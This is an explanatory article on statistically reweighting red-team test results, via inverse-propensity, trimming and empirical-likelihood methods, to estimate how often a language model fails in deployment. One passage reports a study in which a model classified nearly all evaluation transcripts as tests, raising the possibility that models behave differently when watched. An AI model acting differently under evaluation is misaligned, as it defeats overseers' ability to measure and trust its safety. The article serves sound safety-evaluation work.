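# Estimating deployment failure rates from red-team prompts: inverse-propensity and empirical-likelihood weighting

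## Why a red-team failure rate is not a deployment failure rate

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail. Testers send a language model requests for dangerous help, disguised versions of those requests, and the kinds of conversations that earlier models handled badly, then count how many replies break the developer's rules. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in reports called system cards.

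A developer learns from that count how the model behaves under pressure, but people often want to know how frequently it will fail once the public is using it. The two numbers can differ greatly because testers pick prompts that are likely to cause failures, and most users don't send prompts like these. Several statistical methods try to estimate the failure rate in deployment from the test results by weighting each prompt so that the weighted test resembles deployment traffic.

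### The quantity wanted

Let $x$ stand for a prompt, meaning everything the model has in front of it when it replies, including earlier turns of the conversation. The deployment distribution $p(x)$ gives the frequency of each prompt in use. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the model fails on $x$. The deployment failure rate is then

$$\theta=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x),$$

the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn at random from deployment.

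The $f(x)$ in this formula is a probability because language models generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply on one try and a harmful one on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it sampled its words at random, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in the 10,000 tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that even a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query produces, on average, one harmful output a day if the model gets a million queries a day.

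A failure rate also depends on the unit it is measured in. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports failures per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. A long conversation contributes many turns, so a rate per conversation or per user would differ. Here θ is a rate per prompt, which is the same as a rate per turn if $x$ includes the conversation so far. It applies to a particular product and period, since what people ask varies with both.

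A red-team failure rate can be far from θ. Suppose, for example, that 99% of deployment prompts are ordinary and 1% are attacks, and that a red team tests 1,000 prompts, most of them attacks.

| Kind of prompt | Share of deployment | Number in red-team set | Chance of failure | Expected failures in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Attack | 1% | 900 | 20% | 180 |
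| All | 100% | 1,000 | | 181 |

The model fails on 18.1% of prompts in the test. In deployment it fails on $0.99\times 0.01+0.01\times 0.20=1.19\%$ of prompts, about a fifteenth as often. A change in one rate also implies little about the other. If the developer halved the failure rate on ordinary prompts, the deployment rate θ would drop to about 0.7%, but the red-team rate would barely change, from 18.1% to 18.05%.

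Real gaps can be larger. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Challenging Prompts, a set of user conversations picked because existing models had handled them poorly. Sol produced disallowed sexual content on 5.2% of the prompts in that category. By rerunning past conversations through the new model, OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07% of turns in ordinary traffic. Part of that seventyfold difference arises because the first figure covers only difficult prompts about sex, while the second covers everything people type. This difference in the mix of prompts is why a red-team failure rate is not a deployment failure rate. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average production traffic, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) carries the same warning.

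### The reweighting identity

Suppose the red-team prompts come from some other distribution, $q(x)$. The share of failures in the test then estimates $\sum_x q(x)f(x)$. To recover θ, multiply and divide by $q(x)$:

$$\theta=\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[w(x)f(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The deployment failure rate equals the mean of $w(x)f(x)$ over the distribution that produced the red-team set. Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the model fails on prompt $x$, and $w(x)$ is the density ratio, the prompt's density in deployment divided by its density in the red-team distribution. With $n$ tested prompts, the estimate is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the model failed on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise. One reply per prompt is enough for the estimate to be correct on average, because the expected value of $y_i$ is $f(x_i)$.

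Statisticians call this reweighting importance sampling. Angell and colleagues apply it to replies instead of prompts. They hold the prompt fixed, draw replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the unsafe one. They can calculate that ratio because a language model assigns a probability to every reply it might give. Nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a particular prompt, which causes most of the difficulty in reweighting prompts.

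In the invented example, ordinary prompts make up 99% of deployment and 10% of the test, so each gets a weight equal to the ratio, 9.9. Attacks make up 1% of deployment and 90% of the test, so each gets a weight of about 0.011. The single failure on an ordinary prompt then counts as 9.9 failures, and the 180 failures on attacks count as 2 in total. The sum is 11.9 failures per thousand prompts, or 1.19%, which is θ.

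A prompt gets a large weight when it is common in use and rare in the test. Exotic prompts therefore get small weights, and the large ones go to ordinary requests, such as those for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, which red teams have no reason to write. In the example, the estimate of θ depends mostly on the hundred ordinary prompts, and the other 900 add little information about θ. If the model had happened to get through those hundred without a failure, the estimate would have been 0.2%; with two failures, it would have been about 2.2%.

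The same pattern occurs outside language models. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a software package that Meta uses to correct estimates of this kind. One of their examples is a review queue that over-represents flagged content. To estimate from such a queue how much of a platform's content breaks the rules, an analyst has to use the few unflagged posts in it to represent nearly everything on the platform.

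### Two conditions: overlap and covariate shift

The identity holds only under two conditions. One is overlap: every kind of prompt that occurs in deployment must have had a real chance of entering the test, so $q(x)>0$ wherever $p(x)>0$. (Strictly, gaps are harmless where the model never fails, but a tester who has not tried those prompts has no way of knowing that.)

Suppose the test in the same example had included no ordinary prompts. Attacks would get a weight of 0.01, and the estimate would be 0.2%, because it omits the contribution of ordinary traffic. Rescaling the weights to sum to one, a common repair, would raise the estimate to 20%. Neither figure is close to the deployment rate of 1.19%, and nothing in the test data would reveal the error. Overlap fails less completely when some kinds of prompt had a tiny but positive chance of selection. The identity then still holds, but a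 few weights become enormous and the estimate becomes erratic.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they try to extend the results of a clinical trial to patients outside it. Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues (2019), in *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial*, call the condition positivity, and note that a trial's entry rules can violate it because people who do not qualify have no chance of taking part. They often find it sensible to limit the target population to those who could have joined. A red team could likewise make an honest claim about only the kinds of prompt it tested, but that failure rate would no longer be θ. Darmon and colleagues' software flags a result as unreliable when the gap between sample and population is too severe to correct by weighting, and the suggested remedies include narrowing the target or collecting more labels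 where they are missing.

The other condition is that the model has the same chance of failing on a given prompt in the test and in use. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs differs between two settings but the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, contrasts this with concept drift, in which the relation between input and outcome changes. Reweighting is enough to correct for covariate shift, but it can't correct for concept drift, which requires new data or a model of the change.

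Red-team tests can break this condition in mundane ways. OpenAI runs its Challenging Prompts on the bare model, without the additional safeguards that surround it in the product, so a prompt that fails in the test might never fail for a user. A tester who makes the model always take its most likely next word measures a different $f(x)$ from the one users encounter. The graders may also apply a different standard. For this reason, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on how testers elicit the behaviour, how they score it and how they sample, as well as on the model.

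The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified as evaluations at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each set of conventional evaluations and 5.4% of those from real use. This does not prove that a model acts on the difference, but if it does, the weights do not measure the size of the resulting error.

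Almost every long prompt is unique, so nobody can estimate $p(x)$ for whole prompts. Analysts instead replace $x$ with a few features, such as topic, length or a classifier's score for harmful intent, and compare how common those features are in the test and in deployment. The covariate shift assumption then has to hold for the features, which means that prompts sharing the same features must have the same average failure rate in the test as in deployment.

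That is a much stronger assumption. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions in ways that kept the meaning and were not designed as attacks. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings. Red-teamers look for wordings that work, so within any one topic a model will probably fail more often on their prompts than on users' prompts.

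In the invented example, suppose the red team's hundred "ordinary" prompts were actually borderline and failed 1% of the time, while the ordinary prompts that users send fail only 0.1% of the time. The true θ is about 0.3%, but the weighted estimate is still 1.19%, about four times the true rate, even though every weight correctly reflects the shares of the two groups. Finer features would reduce this error, but they would also create more combinations that appear in deployment and not in the test. Making one of the two conditions more believable usually makes the other less believable.

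### Prompts selected from a log and prompts written for the test

So far $q(x)$ has been treated as something an analyst could know. Whether that is realistic depends on where the red-team prompts came from.

Suppose a developer keeps a log of $N$ deployment prompts and picks the red-team set from it by some rule that involves chance. Each logged prompt then has a selection probability $\pi(x)$, also called its propensity: the chance that it enters the red-team set. Prompts turn up in the test in proportion to how common they are and how likely the rule was to pick them, so $q(x)=p(x)\pi(x)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average selection probability across deployment. Rearranging gives

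$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{\alpha}{\pi(x)}.$$

The density ratio is proportional to the inverse of the selection probability. Since $n/N$ estimates the constant of proportionality, the weighted mean becomes $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i/\pi(x_i)$, which is the standard inverse-propensity estimator as Liu and Fan (2021) write it in *Biased-sample empirical likelihood weighting*.

Suppose the log in the example holds a million prompts, and the rule picked 100 of the 990,000 ordinary prompts and 900 of the 10,000 attacks. Each ordinary prompt in the test then represents 9,900 in the log, and each attack about 11. The one ordinary failure and 180 attack failures represent 9,900 + 2,000 = 11,900 failures in the log, or 1.19% again. Because the developer set the selection rule, it didn't have to model what users type. Darmon and colleagues call such weights correct by construction, and distinguish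 them from weights that an analyst has to model because the selection mechanism is unknown.

Many red-team prompts do not come from a log. For its voice model GPT-Live, OpenAI generated test prompts from its safety policies and converted the text to speech. For one set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, it used prompts written by attacker models that had been instructed to get past the defences of earlier GPT models. Nobody selected these prompts from a population of $N$, so they have no selection probability to invert. Some may be strings that no user will ever send.

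Some methods need exactly those two quantities. Liu and Fan say their method crucially requires the analyst to know the size of the population, or of a larger random sample that contains the observed data. They consider this requirement mild, which is true for surveys and missing-data problems, where someone had to draw up a list before sampling from it. But a red team that writes its own prompts has no such list.

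The density ratio $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ can be used even when the red-team prompts were not drawn from deployment traffic, because it only compares the two distributions. To estimate it, an analyst can mix $m$ deployment prompts with the $n$ red-team prompts and train a classifier to distinguish them. If the classifier is calibrated, its odds that a prompt came from deployment are $\frac{m\,p(x)}{n\,q(x)}$, and multiplying by $n/m$ gives $w(x)$. The analyst does not need to run the model on the deployment prompts or grade any replies to them.

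Dahabreh and colleagues studied the equivalent problem in medical trials. In what they call a nested design, the trial sits inside a known group of patients, and researchers can estimate each person's probability of taking part. In a non-nested design, researchers combine the trial with a separately collected sample of non-participants, without knowing what fraction of all non-participants they sampled. They then cannot recover the probability of taking part, however much data they collect. They can still estimate the average outcome among non-participants, because the unknown fraction appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weighted average and cancels. Similarly, an analyst with a separately written red-team set can hope to learn the prompts' relative weights, but not π itself. The relative weights are sufficient if they are rescaled to sum to one.

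Opt-in surveys fall somewhere between the two cases. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) identifies the unknown selection mechanism as the major hurdle for such surveys. It addresses this by using a second, random sample that records the same background facts about people but not the answers of interest. A person who volunteers for a survey is a member of the population, so a selection probability exists even if nobody knows it. It is doubtful that the same is true of a prompt invented by an attack program.

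All of these routes need either a deployment log or a sample of deployment prompts. Outside researchers usually have neither and must use a public dataset such as WildChat, a collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a substitute for OpenAI's private traffic. Weighting a red-team set to resemble WildChat gives an estimate of the failure rate on WildChat, which may differ from θ. Developers have the real traffic, but a developer with a sample of deployment prompts could run the new model on them and count the failures, which raises the question of why it should use weights.

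A developer can estimate θ in three main ways. Inverse-propensity weighting weights each tested prompt by one over its selection probability, or by an estimated density ratio where no such probability exists, and then caps, drops or rescales weights that grow too large. Empirical-likelihood weighting gives the tested prompts the most likely set of probabilities between 0 and 1 that fits the selection probabilities and the size of the log or, in a variant, known averages of deployment traffic. Direct sampling measures failures on a random sample of what users send and does not use the red-team prompts to estimate θ.

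## The case for inverse-propensity weighting and its repairs

Survey statisticians have used inverse-propensity weighting since the mid-twentieth century. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, traces it to Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, who suggested in 1943 that units a survey is less likely to reach should count for more when it does reach them. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson generalized the idea in 1952.

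Inverse-propensity weighting is correct on average under weak conditions, but its estimates vary widely when some selection probabilities are tiny. Statisticians have devised several repairs that make the estimates steadier but add some bias or change the quantity being estimated.

### The estimators and their variance

Take again a red-team set selected from a log of $N$ deployment prompts, with $y_i$ equal to 1 if the model fails on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $D_i$ be 1 if prompt $i$ enters the set, which happens with probability $\pi_i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The inverse-propensity estimator, also called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is then

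$$\hat\theta_{\text{HT}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{D_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Untested prompts have $D_i=0$ and drop out, so the developer needs results only for the prompts it tested. The selection $D_i$ is the only random quantity here, and its mean is $\pi_i$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\theta_{\text{HT}}\big]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

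The probabilities cancel as long as every prompt on which the model fails has a nonzero probability, so the estimator is unbiased for the failure rate in the log. The log is itself a sample of deployment, but a log of a million prompts adds an error of only about 0.01 percentage points when θ is near 1%.

For the variance, suppose the rule decides on each prompt independently. Then $D_i$ has variance $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, and the variances of the separate terms add up:

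$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat\theta_{\text{HT}}\big)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_i(1-\pi_i)}{\pi_i^2}\,y_i^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\Big).$$

Prompts that the model handles safely add nothing to the variance. A failing prompt adds roughly $1/\pi_i$, so one with a selection probability of 1 in 10,000 adds about as much as a thousand with a probability of 1 in 11. If the selections depend on each other, the formula gains a term for each pair of prompts, but small probabilities still inflate the variance in the same way.

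In the example from the previous section, the log holds 990,000 ordinary prompts with $\pi=1/9{,}900$ and 10,000 attacks with $\pi=0.09$. The model fails on 9,900 of the ordinary prompts and 2,000 of the attacks. The ordinary failures contribute $9{,}900\times 9{,}899\approx 98$ million to the sum and the attack failures about 20,000, so testing more attacks would barely reduce the standard error. Dividing the sum by $N^2$ and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.99 percentage points, compared with a true failure rate of 1.19%.

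Hansen and Hurwitz's estimator is for a slightly different procedure, in which the developer makes $n$ separate draws and may draw the same prompt twice. If each draw picks prompt $i$ with probability $r_i$, and $J_k$ is the prompt picked on draw $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{HH}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{y_{J_k}}{N\,r_{J_k}}.$$

This estimator is unbiased for the same reason. When the log is much larger than the test, repeats are rare, $\pi_i$ is close to $n r_i$, and the two estimators give nearly the same result.

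### Normalising the weights

Both estimators can return a failure rate above 100%, because the weights add up to $N$ only on average. The Hájek estimator, or normalised IPW, divides by the sum of the weights actually drawn:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{Hájek}}=\frac{\sum_i D_i\,y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i D_i/\pi_i}.$$

*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) illustrates the benefit of normalizing the weights with ten units that all have the value 1. Nine have a selection probability of one half, and the tenth has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the sample contains four of the nine, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 0.8. If it also contains the tenth, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is 1 in both cases, because the huge weight enters both the numerator and the denominator.

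Normalising introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. The gain in precision can be slight when failures are rare. In large samples, normalising replaces $y_i^2$ in the variance formula with $(y_i-\theta)^2$. For a failing prompt in the example, this changes the term from 1 to $0.988^2$, and the standard error falls only from 0.990 to 0.985 points.

Khan and Ugander also derive when normalising helps. For a failure rate, this depends on the ratio of the average of $1/\pi_i-1$ among failing prompts to its average among all prompts. Normalising lowers the variance if this ratio is above one half, and in the example it is 0.84. A red team that is very good at finding failures lowers the ratio, because the failing prompts are then the ones with high selection probabilities. Below one half, the plain estimator is more precise. Khan and Ugander therefore estimate the best degree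 of normalisation from the data, and prove that in large samples the variance is never higher than that of either standard estimator. Zhao places normalisation in a wider class of corrections that cancel part of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's randomness, and constructs versions that cancel more of it.

### Effective sample size

The usual summary of how much precision unequal weights cost is the effective sample size (ESS), which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For weights $w_i$,

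$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals $n$ when the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. The example has 100 weights of 9,900 and 900 weights of about 11.1. They sum to a million, and their squares sum to about 9.8 billion, so the ESS is $10^{12}/(9.8\times 10^{9})\approx 102$. The developer's 1,000 tested prompts therefore give roughly the same precision as 102 prompts drawn at random from the log.

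If the sample also contained one prompt with a selection probability of one in a million, the ESS would drop to about 4. If the model failed on that prompt, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would be 101% and the Hájek estimate 51%. Normalising keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, but it still gives about half the total weight to one prompt, which can't reliably represent half the log.

ESS depends only on the weights, not on which prompts failed, so an estimate can be badly wrong even when the ESS is high.

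### Thresholds and trimming

A more forceful repair is to limit the weights directly. Zong, Zhu and Zou (2018), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling*, raise every selection probability below a threshold to the threshold and then weight as usual. The bias of the estimated total is

$$\sum_{i:\,\pi_i<t}\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{t}-1\Big)y_i,$$

where $t$ is the threshold. Every term is zero or negative when $y_i$ marks a failure, so this repair can only bias a failure rate downwards. For safety estimates that is the worse direction.

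Zong and colleagues demonstrate the method on 3,000 simulated units, split equally among selection probabilities of 0.2, 0.08 and 0.001. Raising the smallest probabilities to 0.08 cut the mean squared error by 36.7%, from 0.1187 to 0.0751. The variance fell from 0.1187 to 0.0029, and nearly all of the remaining error was squared bias. The estimate was about a third too low because the third of the population with the smallest probabilities now contributed almost nothing to it.

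The same thing happens in the red-team example if the developer raises the ordinary prompts' probabilities from 1/9,900 to 1/1,000. The average estimate falls to 0.30%, a quarter of the true rate, with a standard error of 0.10 percentage points. The repair still lowers the mean squared error by 18%, but a developer who published 0.30% with a narrow interval would mislead readers.

Zong and colleagues set the threshold more cautiously, by sorting the probabilities from smallest to largest and moving up the list as long as the $j$-th is at most $1/(j+1)$. They prove that, with independent selection, the thresholded estimator then never has a larger mean squared error than the original. This rule would leave the red-team example unchanged, since it stops within the 990,000 prompts that share the lowest probability, and it would also leave their own demonstration unchanged. It suits a log with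 only a few under-sampled prompts, but in a red-team set such prompts usually make up most of the traffic.

When the weights are density ratios, the equivalent repair is to cap them at some value $B$. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, use capped ratios to build prediction sets, sets of answers meant to contain the truth with a stated frequency. They point out that a developer can measure how much weight the cap removes. True density ratios average 1 over the test distribution, so the lost weight is 1 minus the average capped ratio. In the example, a cap of 1 gives an average of 0.11, so the cap removes 89% of the deployment weight, and the capped estimate of 0.30% barely limits how high θ could be. Anyone who caps weights should publish the lost weight next to the estimate.

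Trimming drops the prompts with small probabilities. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, studied it for treatment effects, which analysts estimate by comparing treated people with similar untreated people. This is difficult when almost everyone of some type is in one group. Crump and colleagues worked out which subpopulation allows the most precise estimate, and found that keeping people whose probability of treatment lies between 0.1 and 0.9 is a good approximation in many cases. In a well-known dataset on job training, their optimal rule discarded 2,363 of 2,675 people and reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000.

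This changes the quantity being estimated, as the paper's title indicates. Crump and colleagues argue that a precise estimate for some people can be more useful than an imprecise one for everyone, for example when the question is whether a drug harms any group. The same argument applies to red-teaming when the aim is to show that a weakness exists. It doesn't help with estimating θ, because dropping the ordinary prompts in the example leaves only the attacks' failure rate of 20%. The cutoff of 0.1 doesn't suit red-teaming for either purpose, because selection probabilities are small when a log is large, so the cutoff would remove the attacks too.

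Yang and Ding (2017), in *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores*, identify a further problem with dropping observations whose estimated probabilities fall below a cutoff. Chance affects which observations are dropped, and standard methods ignore this uncertainty. Yang and Ding propose reducing observations' weights smoothly to zero near the cutoff instead.

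### Bias-corrected trimming

Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, try to get the stability of trimming while still estimating the original quantity. They first consider how common small probabilities are. Suppose the share of prompts with $\pi\le x$ shrinks like $x^{c}$ as $x$ approaches zero. If $c$ is less than 1, the variance of the weighted outcome is infinite. In any one log the variance is finite, but it keeps growing as larger logs include smaller probabilities. The estimate then converges slowly, and its errors don't follow the bell curve that standard confidence intervals assume. With $c=1/2$, halving the typical error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

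Trimming at a threshold $b$ tames the variance and introduces a downward bias, roughly the share of prompts below $b$ multiplied by their failure rate $f_0$. Ma and Wang choose $b$ to balance the two. For a failure rate their condition becomes

$$b\cdot\Pr(\pi\le b)=\frac{1}{2N f_0}.$$

The rarer the failures among hard-to-reach prompts, the more of those prompts the rule discards. At this threshold the bias is about as large as the standard error, so an ordinary confidence interval would have the wrong centre.

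To correct for the trimming, the analyst fits a line or a quadratic curve relating failure to $\pi$ among the tested prompts with low selection probabilities, uses it to predict the failure rate of the trimmed prompts, and adds the predicted failures back. To get an interval, the analyst repeats the whole calculation on many smaller random subsets of the data and measures how much the estimate varies. The subsets are smaller because the usual bootstrap, which resamples the full dataset, fails when the variance is infinite.

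This correction works if the failure rate changes smoothly with $\pi$ and the test includes enough prompts near the threshold to show how it changes. Ma and Wang warn that the correction can be unreliable if many observations lie at or very near zero, because the curve then has to extend beyond the data. Red-team sets often have many observations there. In the example, the curve's estimate of the ordinary failure rate would depend on the same hundred ordinary prompts as before, so the uncertainty that trimming removed would return.

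### The argument for accepting a wide interval

The difficulties with these repairs support the plain estimator. The hundred ordinary prompts in the example contain too little information to estimate θ precisely, and changing the weights cannot add any. Liu and Fan, who argue for a replacement, quote a 2007 remark by James Robins and colleagues that when a small part of the sample has extremely large weights, "no estimator" of the population mean "can be guaranteed to perform well." On this view, the standard error of 0.99 points correctly describes a weak test, and a smaller one from another method needs an assumption to justify it.

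The plain estimator also makes few assumptions. It needs no model of how failures relate to a prompt's features, and it has no threshold to tune. An outsider with the selection probabilities and test results can recompute the estimate in a spreadsheet and see which prompts affect it most.

The developer can't always count on a wide interval, though, because they have to estimate its width from the same data. In the example, the hundred ordinary prompts have a 37% chance of producing no failures. The estimate would then be about 0.2%, and the usual variance formula, which counts only observed failures, would give an interval of roughly 0.17% to 0.23%. A careful reader could still tell from the ESS of 102 that the test was weak, but not from the interval alone.

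The best way to handle unstable weights is to prevent them, which a developer who draws the test from a log can do by choosing selection probabilities that suit the estimate. For a fixed number of tests, the Horvitz–Thompson variance is smallest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the square root of the chance that the model fails on prompt $i$. In the example, attacks should have 4.5 times the selection probability of ordinary prompts, but the red team gave them 891 times. A test of 957 ordinary prompts and 43 attacks would cut the standard error from 0.99 to 0.33 points.

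A simple random sample of 1,000 prompts would do almost as well, at 0.34 points. Knowing which prompts are attacks helps little here because ordinary prompts cause five-sixths of the failures. Unequal sampling is worthwhile when the developer can predict much more accurately which prompts will cause failures.

### Pinterest's sampling system

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, already has such predictions from models that score content for risk. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year and estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. Violations are rare, so a random sample would contain few of them.

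Each item $j$ gets a sampling weight built from its number of views $C_j$ and its risk score $s_j$:

$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,\big(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon\big).$$

The chance of picking item $j$ on any draw, $p_j$, is the item's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponent $\nu$ controls how strongly sampling favours widely seen items, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly it favours risky ones. Both equal 1 in production. The small positive floor $\epsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection, however harmless it looks. Items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sampling frame.

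A language model labels the sampled items (its mistakes matter a great deal when violations are rare), and the system computes a ratio estimate in which $Y_j$ is 1 for a violation:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{j}C_jY_j/p_j}{\sum_{j}C_j/p_j},$$

with both sums running over the sampled items. This is a Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of violating views divided by a Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of all views. The risk score affects which items the system samples and never serves as a label, so a poor score costs precision without biasing the result. Dobi and colleagues checked this in a simulation by making the score progressively less informative. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, while the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%.

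The dashboards show the ESS, the share of sampled items that break the policy, and the width of the interval. To set up a new policy, a team chooses the interval half-width it needs and calculates the minimum ESS, using the approximation that the half-width is $1.96\sqrt{\theta/\text{ESS}}$. For a prevalence $\theta$ near 0.1% and a half-width of 0.02 percentage points, the minimum is about 96,000. The team then runs a pilot with $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$ for a few days. It raises $\gamma$ only until it finds enough violations, keeping the ESS above the minimum.

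Another simulation by Dobi and colleagues, with 10,000 labels and a violation rate near 0.5%, illustrates the reason for stopping early:

| $\gamma$ | Width of interval (1 = width at $\gamma=1$) | ESS as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1.85 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 2 | about 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.9 | about 0.01 |

At $\gamma=4$, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, compared with 1.9% at $\gamma=1$, but the interval was almost three times as wide because a few low-scoring items with extreme weights dominated each estimate. A red team that picks only the prompts most likely to cause failures makes the same mistake of undersampling low-scoring ones.

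The table also shows that ESS can mispredict the width of the interval. ESS fell by more than half between $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$. Under the approximation, this should have widened the interval by about 50%, but the interval narrowed by 46%. Violating items tend to have high scores and therefore small weights, which Kish's formula doesn't account for, so Dobi and colleagues track the number of violations alongside the ESS. In production, using the risk scores increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 across three policy areas.

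The floor guarantees overlap but doesn't keep the weights moderate. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, as in the simulations, an item scoring almost zero could have nearly a million times the weight of one scoring 1. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, bounds the density ratio by including the target distribution in the sampling mixture. If a share $a$ of the test prompts is drawn at random from deployment, then $q(x)\ge a\,p(x)$ and no density ratio can exceed $1/a$, so drawing a tenth of the prompts this way would cap the ratio at 10.

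An AI developer could copy this design by scoring logged prompts for risk, sampling them according to the scores, and running the new model on the sample. Each logged prompt counts once, so the term for views disappears. The scores would probably be less accurate than Pinterest's, because Pinterest scores the content it will label, whereas a developer must predict how a new model will respond to a prompt.

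### Importance sampling over replies

Weighting by known probabilities has worked well for language models in Angell and colleagues' study of harmful replies. They drew replies from an unsafe version of the model, which they steered by adding the average difference between its activations on safe and unsafe examples as it wrote. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but it also produces replies that the real model would hardly ever give, and the weights become erratic.

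They limited this problem in two ways. The sampler could mix the unsafe model's probabilities with the real model's at each word, or it could let the unsafe model write the opening words and the real model finish. With either method, the sampler can still produce any reply the real model could give, as the overlap condition requires. They then used a tenth of the prompts to choose the steering strength, the degree of mixing and the switching point.

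Angell and colleagues found that the estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. At that probability, sampling the real model 500 times would produce no harmful reply 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the results cover only the prompts the researchers chose.

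The method works because both probabilities in each weight can be computed, whereas the probabilities of users' prompts cannot. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) applied importance sampling to inputs, and it beat random sampling for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. But they defined the input distributions themselves, drawing each word or character independently from fixed lists, so they could calculate $p(x)$ exactly. Angell and colleagues suggest, as future work, building a model of ordinary users' prompts. Its probabilities would be estimates, and any errors in them would carry over into the weights.

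The same is true of the density ratios that a developer estimates for hand-written prompts. The variance formulas above treat the weights as exact. If the ordinary prompts' weights in the example were twice their correct values, the unnormalised estimate would average 2.18% instead of 1.19%, and the confidence interval would not account for the error.

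## The case for empirical-likelihood weights built from selection probabilities

All the repairs described so far start from the weight $1/\pi_i$ and then cap, rescale or correct it. Liu and Fan (2023), in *Biased-sample empirical likelihood weighting for missing data problems*, avoid dividing by $\pi_i$. They use empirical-likelihood weights (ELW), which are the weights that make the observed test most likely. These weights add up to one and stay finite even if a selection probability is zero, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a threshold.

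Liu and Fan address missing-data problems, such as surveys in which some people don't answer. A log of deployment prompts has the same structure, because the developer has all $N$ prompts but has tested only $n$ of them and doesn't know whether the model fails on the rest.

### Empirical likelihood

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under some proposed explanation, and maximum likelihood picks the explanation that makes this probability largest. Most applications assume that the data follow a particular family of curves, such as the bell curve. *Empirical likelihood ratio confidence intervals for a single functional* (Owen, 1988) shows how to do without that assumption. The analyst gives the $n$ observations probabilities $p_i$ that sum to one, and treats the product $p_1p_2\cdots p_n$ as the likelihood. Without further information, the product is largest when every $p_i$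 equals $1/n$, so the mean weighted by the $p_i$ is the ordinary average.

Outside information changes the probabilities. Suppose each observation has a value $z_i$, and the analyst knows that $z$ averages zero in the population. The most likely probabilities that satisfy $\sum_i p_iz_i=0$ are

$$p_i=\frac{1}{n(1+\lambda z_i)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a single number that a computer finds by trial and error. If $z$ is −1 for one of four observations and 1 for the other three, then $\lambda$ is 0.5. The lone observation gets a probability of 1/2, and the others get 1/6 each.

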